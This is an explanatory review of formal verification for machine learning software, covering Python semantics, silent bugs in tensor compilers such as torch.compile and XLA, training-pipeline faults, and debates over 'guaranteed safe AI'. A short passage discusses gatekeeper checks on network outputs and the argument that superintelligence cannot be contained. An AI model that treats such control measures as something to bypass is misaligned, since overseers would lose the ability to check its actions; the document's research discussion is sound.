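# Formal Verification of Machine Learning Software: Python, Tensor Frameworks and Their Verifiable Subsets

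## What does it mean to verify a machine learning software stack?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated specification on every input the proof covers. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, operating-system kernels and aircraft controllers. Machine learning software is a newer and messier target. People write most of it in Python, using a tensor framework such as PyTorch or JAX. The framework is a library whose basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The framework and the tools beneath it turn the Python code into programs for a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator, a chip that does many arithmetic operations at once. These layers make up the machine learning software stack. Verifying the stack means proving that the chip computes the function the Python code describes.

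### One small model on its way to the chip

Take a model with two inputs and two outputs. A linear layer multiplies the input vector x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers by zero. A loss measures how far the result y lies from a target t. In PyTorch:

```python
def loss(x, t, W, b):
    z = W @ x + b
    y = torch.relu(z)
    return ((y - t) ** 2).mean()
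```

Let W have the rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), and let b be (0.5, 0). For x = (1, 2), the linear layer gives (−2.5, 2.5), and ReLU turns this into (0, 2.5). The loss against the target (0, 2) is 0.125.

The Python interpreter translates the source text into bytecode and executes the bytecode one operation at a time. It looks up what `@` refers to only at run time. Python has no built-in matrix multiplication, and W is a PyTorch tensor, so the interpreter passes the operation to PyTorch.

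PyTorch receives tensor objects, each with a shape, a number type, a device and an address in memory. It checks that the shapes fit, picks a routine for the device and produces a new tensor. During training it also records every operation so that it can later apply the chain rule backwards to compute the gradient, which is the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Here the gradient for W has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 1), because ReLU set the first output to zero. The stack must therefore correctly compute both the function the author wrote and the derivative that PyTorch generates from it.

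PyTorch can run operations one by one as Python reaches them. For speed, it can also extract the whole tensor program first (graph capture), which here gives a graph of six operations (multiply, add, ReLU, subtract, square, mean) with known number types and no Python left in it. A compiler rewrites this graph through several intermediate representations and merges neighbouring operations. For example, the addition of b and the ReLU can share one pass over memory. The compiler produces kernels, which are small programs for the accelerator that receive little more than addresses and sizes. In the merged kernel, each thread reads one entry of Wx, adds the matching entry of b and writes the larger of the sum and zero. The accelerator runs machine instructions that take in and produce bytes, which represent rounded floating-point numbers rather than the real numbers in the formula.

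### Specifications, soundness and trust

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. A weak one for this model would be that no kernel ever reads outside its arrays. A much stronger one is that, for every x, W and b,

$$y_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big).$$

Even this leaves something open, namely whether the arithmetic is real or floating-point. A proof delivers what the specification contains and nothing else.

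An analysis is sound if, within its stated assumptions, it never declares a program free of an error the program can have. It is complete if it never raises a false alarm.

The trusted computing base is everything unproved that must be correct for a proof to hold of the running system. If a team proves that a compiler's graph rewrites preserve meaning, the base still includes the interpreter, the capture step, the kernels, the driver, the chip and the specification. It also includes the program that checks the proof, though this can be small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a checker for the proof language Metamath written in 300 lines of Python, but running it adds an interpreter, an operating system and a processor to the base. The hardware is a practical concern, since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers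 have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips they run on.

The methods for gaining confidence in software differ mainly in how many executions they cover. On the small model they look like this:

- Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. The input (1, 2) gives (0, 2.5), as it should, and that leaves (1, 3) open.
- Bounded model checking has a solver search all executions up to a fixed size for a violation. No batch of up to 8 inputs makes the kernel read outside its arrays; a batch of 9 still might.
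- Sound static analysis computes, without running the program, a set that contains every possible result. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first output lies between 0 and 1.5.
- Translation validation checks one output of a compiler against its input. This merged kernel computes the same function as this graph, and the next compilation needs a new check.
- A machine-checked proof establishes a theorem that a small program inside a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, has checked step by step. Merging an addition with a ReLU preserves the result for every graph.

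These methods can't quite be ranked from weakest to strongest, because a machine-checked proof that a kernel stays inside its arrays doesn't show that it adds the right numbers, while an ordinary test may catch an addition error in a second.

### Rice's theorem and the ways around it

No single tool can take any program and any specification and always answer correctly whether the program meets the specification. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

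No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever returns a negative number. For any program p, we can build a program q that runs p and then returns −1. If p finishes, q returns a negative number, and if p runs forever, q returns nothing. A tool that could decide whether every such q ever returns a negative number could therefore decide whether any given p finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do. Python is general enough to express this construction, so this limit applies to it in full.

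But the theorem only rules out a tool that is fully automatic, always finishes, is always right, and accepts every program. It doesn't rule out a tool that lacks any one of these properties. Urban's lecture slides *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (2024) describe the usual trade-offs. Deductive verification can express almost anything but needs a person to guide the proof. Model checking gives definite answers, but about a model of the software rather than the software itself. Static analysis by abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with sets that contain them, is automatic and sound but sometimes reports errors in correct programs.

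Her worked example shows where such an alarm comes from. Two inputs lie between 0 and 1. One neuron computes their sum plus 4, so its value lies in [4, 6]. Another computes half their sum plus 3, so its value lies in [3, 4]. A neuron in the next layer subtracts the second value from the first. Interval arithmetic takes the extremes, 4 − 4 and 6 − 3, and gets the range [0, 3]. The true range is [1, 2], because both neurons rise and fall with the same inputs. The overestimate grows by the output layer, where interval arithmetic puts the two scores in [0, 10] and [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so the analysis cannot show that the first class always wins. Representing each neuron as a linear formula in the inputs narrows the ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that it does. Both analyses are sound, but interval arithmetic is too coarse to prove this property.

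The other approach is to restrict the programs. With its weights fixed, the small model's graph has no loop that could run forever, and its two 32-bit inputs allow 2^64 combinations, so every question about its outputs is decidable by trying them all. At a billion inputs per second, that would take nearly six centuries, so the obstacle is running time rather than computability. This is why it is worth looking for a verifiable subset, a restricted part of a language or framework for which a sound analysis exists.

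People still cite the theorem to argue that safe AI is impossible. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues reasoned that a superintelligent system could run any program, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, and that nobody can therefore show such a system to be safe. A response from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objects that the same reasoning would make all programs unpredictable. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers routinely reason about far larger ones. The objection seems right, because undecidability concerns the class of all programs, and a developer can choose which one to build.

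### Correct software and a well-behaved network

People often run two questions together. One is whether the software computes the function its author wrote. The other is whether the trained function behaves well. Most of the literature on "neural network verification" is about the trained function. Its standard property is robustness, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state for a network f around an input x̂:

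$$\forall x:\ \|\hat{x}-x\|\le\epsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \|f(\hat{x})-f(x)\|\le\delta.$$

One property requires that changing the input by at most ε changes the output by at most δ. Other properties are specific to the application. ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, is a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in.

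Even a perfect stack does not guarantee such properties. Suppose the linear layer and ReLU control a brake, with distance d and speed v as inputs, and training on data with a flipped sign produces the brake pressure max(0, 0.1d − 0.05v). When an obstacle is 2 metres ahead and the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, the formula gives zero, so the car does not brake. This could happen even if every layer of the stack had a machine-checked proof, because the proofs would show only that the chip computes the formula as specified.

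Conversely, a theorem can be true of a network but false of the compiled program that runs it. In the small model above, the first output is provably 0 whenever x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 1, because x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5 is then at most −0.5 and ReLU turns negative values into 0. But if a faulty compiler applies the ReLU before adding b, the chip returns 0.5 on that whole region, without a crash or a warning (a silent miscompilation).

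Existing verifiers have a gap of just this shape. They read a network from a file in the exchange format ONNX, so what they prove holds of the translated network f\* and not of f itself, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. ONNX has no formal semantics that would let anyone prove the translation faithful. When they looked in September 2024, its documentation explained the convolution operator in a single sentence, and for other operators it referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. The translation therefore belongs to the trusted base of every such proof. (TorchLean, a framework written inside the proof assistant Lean, is an attempt to give the network and the proof one shared definition.)

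Another gap lies between the network and the program that calls it. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues consider a car that must stay on a road 6 metres wide in a shifting crosswind, with a sensor that may be off by 0.25 metres. They prove in the proof assistant Agda that the car stays on the road if its controller satisfies a certain inequality whenever the last two readings lie within 3.25 metres of the centre. The controller is a three-layer network, and a specialised solver checks that it satisfies the inequality. The surrounding code rescales positions from [−4, 4] metres to [0, 1] before passing them to the network, so the solver checks inputs from 0.09375 to 0.90625, which correspond to positions within 3.25 metres of the centre. If the deployed code rescaled from [−5, 5] instead, the solver's result would still be true, but the car could leave the road. Their language, Vehicle,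 lets users write the property once, in metres, and compiles it for training, for the solver and for Agda.

The work is divided between proof assistants and specialised solvers because the solvers can handle much larger networks. Daggitt and colleagues report that proof assistants alone have verified networks of a few hundred neurons, while solvers have verified networks with millions.

### What "guaranteed safe AI" asks of the software

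Some researchers want to use proof for much more than compiler correctness. Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for failures are levels 4 and 5. Strong guarantees, in their view, start at level 8, where a finite run at least shows how much of the system's state space remains unchecked. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read.

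The world model can be simpler when the system being verified is software. In one of their examples, a language model translates C code into Rust. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent and the Rust version to lack certain classes of vulnerability. Checking a tensor compiler is the same problem. In a more ambitious example, AI systems infer what legacy software was meant to do, then replace it with verified versions. The inference is the step most likely to fail, because bugs in the old code can be mistaken for intended behavior, and the new code would then be proved to reproduce them.

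Tegmark and Omohundro go further, arguing that deployed code should carry a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and that hardware, including GPUs, should run only code with such a proof. They expect that this code will generally not be a neural network, because the internals of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary, provable code. PyTorch would be used in development but would no longer be part of the deployed stack. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explains "provable" as meaning that harm is impossible under the laws of physics.

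Their argument that this is the only path rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find it. The inference from a missing proof to a possible violation holds for a finite machine, because checking every state is itself a proof. But it puts no useful limit on the proof's length, so a team that has failed to find a proof cannot conclude that the system is unsafe. The inference also covers only the machine as modelled.

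The main published criticism is that proofs apply to symbol systems and not to the world, as Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, which gave them a guarantee against faults internal to that software but not against a failed landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so proofs about code cannot address the other 80%. He thinks modelling threats such as harmful DNA is hopeless, because in 2022 researchers could simulate only 20 minutes of the life of one minimal cell. A reader commented on the essay that this is a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues also ask for narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed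 pathogens.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true and useful even when nobody knows the temperature. This applies the interval analysis described above to the world instead of to neurons, and it has the same weakness, which is that a bound can be sound but too loose to be useful. A commenter who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper expects the bounds to be that loose and calls the agenda vaporware. Ammann narrows the claim. She thinks the approach fits power grids and supply chains but does not think it is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify what safe output would be.

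In a comment under the same essay, Omohundro concedes that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. He defends "gatekeepers" instead. The network must produce both a solution and a proof that the solution meets its specification, and a small trusted program checks the proof before the solution can affect anything. If a faulty compiler corrupts the network, its proofs fail the check, and the system becomes less useful but no less safe. Verification would then shift from the network and its compiler to the gatekeeper, the specification, and whatever keeps the network from bypassing them.

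In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software. He denies that this can replace work on AI safety, partly because a developer who built only such tools would lose out to developers of generally capable AI. Ammann answers that verified software for critical infrastructure would be a large gain even if the method were never extended to the physical world. The two sides largely agree about the software itself, and even Dickson accepts the guarantee for the Mars lander's code.

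## What goes wrong in unverified stacks?

The value of a proof about this software depends on which errors it would rule out. In *XLA from the Trenches*, Cano, Saadat and colleagues (2026) rank three grades of compiler failure by how hard they are to find. They work at Google on XLA:TPU, the compiler that turns tensor programs into machine code for Google's accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

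- In a compile-time crash, the compiler stops before it has produced a program, and its error trace points to the faulty step.
- In a runtime crash, the compiler produces a program that then fails on the chip, for example because it reads from an invalid address or waits forever for a signal. Engineers need a real chip to see this, but they do see it.
- In a silent numerical error, the program runs to the end and returns wrong numbers. During training, this looks like an unstable run or a weak model.

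Proofs are most useful for ruling out silent compiler errors, because engineers notice a crash but may not suspect the compiler when a program runs normally and returns a wrong result.

### Wrong results from PyTorch's compiler

In PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, a front end called TorchDynamo extracts a graph from Python bytecode, and a back end called TorchInductor translates the graph into C++ or into Triton, a language for GPU kernels. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the compiler's silent errors from PyTorch's public issue tracker. They found 2,542 closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that mention `torch.compile`, and narrowed them to 116 bugs by removing 581 feature requests and calls for help, 379 issues about something else, 1,329 with other symptoms such as crashes, 93 that developers had not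 confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 without a clear cause.

The study's three main types add up to only about 91%. Ten further bugs fall outside them:

| Where the error arises | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 44 | 37.9% | Generated C++ code omits a special case and loses accuracy |
| Memory | 39 | 33.6% | A change to one tensor fails to reach another that shares its memory |
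| Graph capture and reuse | 23 | 19.8% | The compiler reuses an old graph after the model's state has changed |
| Toolchain settings | 5 | 4.3% | A compiler flag permits unsafe floating-point shortcuts |
| Precision | 3 | 2.6% | The compiler converts an intermediate value to 16 bits |
| External libraries | 2 | 1.7% | The Triton compiler contains an error |

These figures describe the compiler up to April 2025. They do not show how many silent errors remain, because the set contains only errors that somebody noticed, reported and traced to a cause. But such errors were not rare. In the last year of the data, 138 of the 296 reports that PyTorch's developers gave high priority concerned `torch.compile`, and 57 of those 138 were about silently wrong output, almost as many as were about crashes.

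In one of the graph bugs, a model keeps a counter and returns the next entry of the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 at each call. After compilation, six calls returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The compiler reuses a graph as long as certain run-time checks, called guards, succeed, and the guards did not track the counter properly. Each graph may have been correct when the compiler made it, so a proof about single graphs could have missed the error. To rule out the error, a proof would have to show that whenever the guards succeed, the reused graph still computes what Python would compute.

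The best-known failure occurred during training. Li and colleagues report that when the developers of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained it with `torch.compile`, a silent compiler error kept the model from converging and drastically reduced its performance. A proof that the compiled training step computes the same loss and gradients as the Python code would have ruled out this error, whichever part of the compiler caused it. A proof about the trained network would not have helped, because there was no properly trained network to verify.

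### Errors in reading Python

TorchDynamo has to imitate Python's behavior while it extracts the graph. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied its failures by analysing 123 confirmed bugs from June 2024 to June 2025. Of these, 88 caused crashes, 28 caused wrong or inconsistent results and 7 caused timeouts. The authors note that people find and report crashes more easily, so the true share of silent errors is probably higher.

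Most of these failures come from features that make Python flexible. In one case, a programmer had defined when two objects of a class count as equal. Python derives "not equal" from that definition, but the compiled code used the built-in comparison instead and silently returned the wrong answer. In another, a model extended a list by applying each layer to the list's last element. Python updates the list after every layer, but the compiled code kept reading an outdated last element.

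A proof that starts from the extracted graph would have caught neither error, because the graph was already wrong. To exclude them, a proof has to start from the Python program, which requires a formal definition of how Python compares objects, runs iterators, handles exceptions and so on. An easier alternative is a front end that accepts only a small part of Python and rejects everything else, which would turn these silent errors into error messages.

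Developers have mostly patched the cases that users reported. After one fix to exception handling, two other issues with the same root cause remained open. To look for more such bugs, Yuan and colleagues had a language model write ten small tests for each of 17 root causes and ran all 170 on PyTorch 2.10, with and without compilation. This method, which requires no definition of Python, exposed 23 new bugs, and developers have confirmed 15 of them.

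### What differential testing finds and misses

Comparing a compiled run with an uncompiled one is called differential testing. It takes little work because the uncompiled program serves as the specification. A fuzzer generates the test programs automatically, which makes it practical to run many more tests.

*Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents OATest, a fuzzer that extracts operator patterns known to trigger particular optimizations from the compiler's own tests and inserts them into random graphs. In two weeks it found 56 previously unknown bugs in two other compilers, TVM and ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42 and fixed 24. No verification project could examine two large compilers in that time. But a fuzzer can only find bugs in code it runs, and NNSmith, an older fuzzer, reached only about a quarter of the branches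 in TVM's optimization code in 12 hours.

Li and colleagues tested how many known `torch.compile` bugs existing fuzzers could catch. Of their 116 bugs, they used the 77 that they could reproduce on ordinary hardware and match to a fix. They ran five fuzzers on the affected versions, and together these caught 26 of the bugs, or 33.8%. The fuzzers caught 17 of 33 operator bugs, 6 of 22 memory bugs and none of the 15 graph bugs. The test somewhat understates the fuzzers' effectiveness, because it could not include bugs they had helped to remove before a release.

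The fuzzers missed all the graph bugs because the models they generated rarely contained the kind of Python that graph capture mishandles, and because the usual procedure runs the compiled model only once, so an error like the stuck counter can't show up. The missed operator bugs are a better argument for proof, since a proof about an operator covers all of its permitted inputs. In 13 of 16 cases, a single operator was at fault, and at least one fuzzer had tested it, but never with the extreme value or unusual parameter that triggers the error.

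Knowledge of past bugs improves testing. Li and colleagues built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to turn each of the 116 old bugs into rules for altering PyTorch's existing tests. It found 23 new silent errors. Developers confirmed all of them, fixed 10 and marked 14 as high priority. More than half of the 23 involved memory. In one, a tensor x has the row (0, 2). The program joins x to another tensor, swaps the first two columns of the joined tensor and adds x. Joining makes a copy, so the swap should leave x unchanged, and the result should be (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). The compiled program returned (4, 0), as if the swap had also changed x. A proof about tensors as mathematical objects would not have caught this bug, because mathematical objects do not share memory. The proof has to cover the step where the compiler decides which tensors may share memory addresses.

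### Escaped errors at Google

Google tests XLA far more heavily than most software. Cano and colleagues count more than 40,000 test definitions, which expand into nearly 200,000 distinct test cases and well over a million executions across all supported types of hardware. Silent errors still escaped because there are far too many possible combinations of merged operations, tile sizes, memory layouts and compiler settings to test, and because some errors only show after weeks of training, which is too much training to repeat for every change to the compiler.

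The team therefore looked for errors in three ways. It wrote a generator of random programs. It also used Google's autotuner, which tries unusual settings on production kernels to make them faster, and added a check that compares each candidate's output with the output under the default settings. The check adds almost no work, because the autotuner runs the kernels anyway, but it cannot detect an error that the default settings share. Finally, the team used groups of AI agents to read the compiler's source code, write tests aimed at particular steps, reproduce failures and draft small fixes. Other agents review each fix, and human maintainers must approve it. This work has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and another 103 findings are under review.

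Most of the fixed bugs were silent errors, but the team had steered the agents away from crashes, so this proportion doesn't reflect how common silent errors are among all bugs. False alarms were a persistent problem. Random inputs produced square roots of negative numbers, and harmless rounding differences looked like errors. The team found that engineers ignore the reports when even 5% are false alarms, and it put as much work into removing false alarms as into the fuzzers themselves.

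The automated campaigns found 43% of their defects in the lowest layer, where the compiler arranges loops, registers and memory for the chip. Another 25% were in graph rewrites, 14% in the handling of number formats, and the rest in two specialised parts of the compiler. These shares depend on where the agents searched, but if they are roughly right, verifying only the graph rewrites would have ruled out about a quarter of these defects.

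Three of the errors would have demanded quite different proofs:

- A program writes to position 5 of an array with 300 entries. The compiler rewrote this as a comparison of the index with every position, but it numbered the positions with 8-bit integers, which repeat after 256 values. Position 261 therefore also counted as position 5, and the program overwrote both. A proof of the rewrite catches this if it models 8-bit integers. Over ordinary mathematical integers the rewrite is correct, and the proof would succeed.
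- A kernel adds partial sums to the same piece of output on successive visits. To save a few bytes, the compiler left out the record of which pieces the kernel had already visited, and a later visit overwrote the earlier sum. With partial sums of 3 and 4, the result would be 4 instead of 7. The graph was correct, so only a proof about the translation from graph to loops would have caught this.
- A program rounds x to 16 bits, converts it back and subtracts it from x to obtain the rounding error. XLA kept all values in 32 bits, so the result was x − x = 0 for all 131,072 elements. XLA's default precision policy permits this. A proof that the compiler obeys its own policy would have gone through.

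Google's fuzzing had flagged the overwritten sums a few days before a customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100, but the engineers had not yet fixed the bug. After this, the team prioritized a similar finding, and the fix was already on its way when another customer reported losing about 30% of its top-ranked search results.

### The missing token at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how bugs in its serving software worsened answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. Claude produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then chooses at random among the likely ones.

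One of the three errors was in XLA. Its history began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to mismatched number formats. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but XLA had moved some operations to 32 bits, so different operations could identify different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025, the company deployed new sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround.

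The workaround had also hidden another error. The code used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens quickly. This operation may make mistakes among the unlikely tokens, but on TPUs, for certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Whether it failed depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

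A proof of the compiler would not have caught the disagreement between number formats, because it was expected behavior under a setting that is on by default. Trying to prove that the sampling code always keeps the most probable token would have exposed it, because the proof would have failed. To catch the top-k error, a proof would have to cover the translation to TPU code for every batch size, and someone would have to specify which results "approximate" top-k may return. Anthropic fixed the problem by switching to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient but much simpler to specify.

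The other two incidents had different causes. In one, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour. A verified compiler would not have helped, because the error occurred before any tensor program ran. In the other, a misconfiguration on the TPU servers made an optimization occasionally assign high probability to absurd tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. A proof could rule this out only if it covered the deployed configuration as well as the code.

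Ordinary evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Any test that scores only the quality of the final answer can miss such mistakes. A single wrong token violates an exact specification even if the rest of the answer is good.

### Training runs that look healthy

Training adds software that prepares data, spreads the model over many chips, and saves and restores its state. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system at Amazon that checks each of these parts against a reference produced independently of the code under test, such as files from the model's official release. In September and October 2026 they tested five recent models on three training frameworks and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs where the loss had fallen as usual and every check for stable training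 had passed.

Their examples show how many separate theorems a verified training run would need:

| Fault | Effect | What a proof would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The data software left out the token that ends a reply | The model did not learn to stop | Training data matches the official format |
| Loading transposed weight matrices in all 32 experts (parallel subnetworks) of gpt-oss-20b | The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell | Loading keeps every weight in its place |
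| The software summed a gradient across eight chips twice | Some weights received eight times their gradient | The parallel program equals the program for one chip |
| A resumed run did not restore the optimizer's step count | The loss differed by up to 3.7% from an uninterrupted run | Saving and loading return the same state |
| 16-bit weights were too coarse for small updates | 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not | Rounding cannot cancel an update |

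None of these rows requires a theorem about the trained network, and only the eightfold gradient concerns how the software transforms a tensor program. Wen and colleagues cite two proof tools for that row. TrainVerify proves that a parallel execution plan is equivalent to the plan for a single device, and Entangle checks a distributed model against its sequential version. They point out that such comparisons can miss a fault in model code that both versions share. For example, a proof of equivalence can succeed when both versions contain the same wrong layer.

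## Can Python be formally verified?

Proving that a compiler translates Python correctly requires an exact definition of what Python programs mean, and no complete one exists. The official Language Reference defines Python's grammar, but its description of what programs do is far from complete and often vague, according to *An Executable Structural Operational Formal Semantics for Python* (Köhl, 2021). When the reference leaves a question open, people settle it by running CPython, the standard interpreter.

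### What "a + b" depends on

Consider an addition `a + b` somewhere inside a Python function. To say what it computes, an analysis has to establish:

1. Which variables the names refer to. They can belong to the function, to an enclosing function, to the module or to Python itself. If the function assigns to `a` anywhere, even in a branch that never runs, `a` normally belongs to the function, and reading it before an assignment raises an error.
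2. Which objects the variables hold at that moment. Any code that can reach the module may have changed its global variables.
3. The class of each object. `1 + 2` is 3, `"1" + "2"` is `"12"`, `[1] + [2]` is the list `[1, 2]`, and `True + True` is 2.
4. Which method performs the addition. Python normally looks for a method called `__add__` in the class of `a` and then in that class's ancestors, in a fixed order. If this method is missing or declines the operands, Python tries `__radd__` from the class of `b`. It tries `__radd__` first if the class of `b` is a subclass of the class of `a` with its own version of that method.
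5. Whether any code has replaced the method since the program defined the class.
6. What the method does. It can run any code at all, so an addition may change other objects, raise an exception or return something that isn't a number.
7. What the compiled code does, if the method is written in C or C++. For PyTorch tensors this depends on the shapes, number types and devices of both operands, and on settings such as whether PyTorch is recording operations for the gradient.

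A C compiler fixes most of this before the program runs, but in Python nearly every item can change from one execution of the line to the next.

The last item alone can change the result. In the small model from the first section, Wx is (−3, 2.5) and b is (0.5, 0), so the sum is (−2.5, 2.5). If b is a column with two rows instead of a plain vector, PyTorch stretches both operands to a common shape (broadcasting) and returns a matrix with the rows (−2.5, 3) and (−3, 2.5). The rest of the function accepts the matrix without an error, and the loss comes out as 0.3125 instead of 0.125.

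### The features that cause the trouble

Python attaches types to objects, not variables, so an analysis has to infer the variables' types. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) compared five inference tools on 50 real projects with their type annotations removed. The best was the paper's own tool, which recovered the exact type in about 25% of the places. Annotations help, but the interpreter doesn't enforce them, so a function whose parameter is annotated `int` will accept a string.

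Programs can also replace methods while they run:

```python
class Money:
    def __init__(self, cents):
        self.cents = cents
    def __add__(self, other):
        return Money(self.cents + other.cents)

Money.__add__ = lambda self, other: Money(0)
```

The last line could be in any module. A proof that `__add__` adds correctly therefore applies to the running program only if it also rules out such replacements everywhere else. Even reading an attribute can run code. *Python: The Full Monty* (Politz, Martinez and colleagues, 2013) explains that `o.x` is really a call to a method named `__getattribute__`, which a class can override and which may call further methods. PyTorch uses such hooks. Its base class for models keeps the weights in a separate dictionary and finds them through its own lookup method.

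Reflection lets a program inspect and change itself. `getattr(o, name)` reads the attribute named by the string `name`, so an analysis has to predict that string. The built-in function `locals` returns the local variables of the function that calls it, and a program can pass `locals` around like any other value. Politz and colleagues give the example of a function `f` that receives a function `g` and returns `g()`. If `g` is `locals`, the call exposes all of `f`'s variables. An analysis that cannot rule this out has to assume that any call to an unknown function may read the caller's variables. `eval` and `exec` run text as code, so the analysis has to predict an entire program.

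Python programs do much of their work outside Python. NumPy and PyTorch carry out their arithmetic in compiled C, C++ and GPU code, where Python's rules don't apply. For example, a 32-bit C integer can't grow arbitrarily large as a Python integer can.

Politz and colleagues came to regard scope, the rules for which variable a name refers to, as the most likely obstacle to sound analysis. These rules cause difficulty even in a program with no reflection and no replaced methods:

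```python
def f(x):
    class C:
        x = 4
        def g(self):
            return x
    return C

f(1)().g()
```

The call returns 1, not 4, because name lookup inside a method skips the variables of the enclosing class. When the team used three commercial or widely used editors to rename a variable in a similar eight-line program, all three got it wrong in some way.

### Defining what Python programs mean

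A formal semantics gives mathematical rules for what each language construct does, and proofs about programs rely on these rules. Politz and colleagues defined a semantics for Python by translating programs into a small core language and giving rules for how that language runs. For example, the translation turns `n + m` into a call to the `__add__` method of `n`, a simplification that leaves out `__radd__`.

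Generators show why the translation was hard. A generator is a function that pauses at each `yield`, hands back a value and later resumes. The textbook translation moves everything after the `yield` into a new inner function and calls it on resumption. This fails in Python because an assignment such as `x += 1` inside the new function refers to a new variable `x`, which has no value yet. The team had to translate Python's scope rules into conventional ones before it could convert the generators.

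They could not prove that the result matches Python, since no formal definition of Python existed to compare it with, so they tested it instead. They adapted 205 tests, about 2,600 lines of code, from CPython's test suite, and their system gave the same results as CPython on all of them. However, a single test could take over an hour under the formal rules, so they ran the tests on a separate, faster interpreter for the core language. The tests therefore support the rules only indirectly. The tests also left out features the semantics did not cover, including `exec`, metaclasses (classes that control how Python creates other classes) and native libraries. One reviewer of the accompanying software still found a bug in iteration with generators.

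Köhl wrote semantic rules for a fragment of Python 3.7 from which a tool automatically derives an interpreter, so every test exercises the rules themselves. Guth's earlier *A formal semantics of Python 3.3* took a similar approach using the K framework, which generates an interpreter and analysis tools from a language definition. Guth's semantics is also partial, and he checked it against unit tests.

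These definitions are useful, but they are part of the trusted computing base of any proof that relies on them, because tests are the only evidence that they agree with CPython. They also go out of date, and none of the Python versions they describe can run a current release of PyTorch.

### Verifiers and the Python they accept

Most verifiers accept a verifiable subset of Python rather than defining the full language. They translate that subset into a language that already has a verifier, and reject or ignore the rest of Python. The tools differ in how much of the language they support and how strong a property they prove.

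The weakest useful property is that values match their types. Lu, Greenman and colleagues (2022) describe Static Python, a typed version of the language that engineers at Instagram developed and run in production. It accepts ordinary Python modules but guarantees types only in code that uses its annotations, and it inserts run-time checks where untyped values enter typed code. Each check takes constant time, so for a parameter of type `Dict[str, int]` it confirms only that the argument is a dictionary, not that the keys are strings and the values integers. To guarantee those types as well, programmers must use a `CheckedDict`, which checks each entry that untyped code writes. The guarantees cover only classes that are defined at the top level of a module and have at most one parent, and the type system gives only coarse types to functions passed as values.

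Lu and colleagues then wrote a formal model of the core of Static Python and tested it with random programs and 265 tests adapted from the language's own suite. The modelling exposed 21 significant issues in the implementation, including five soundness bugs, which let a value violate its type even though the system had accepted the program. Skilled engineers had designed this subset to be sound and were already running it on a very large web service, so designing a restricted language to be sound does not guarantee that it is.

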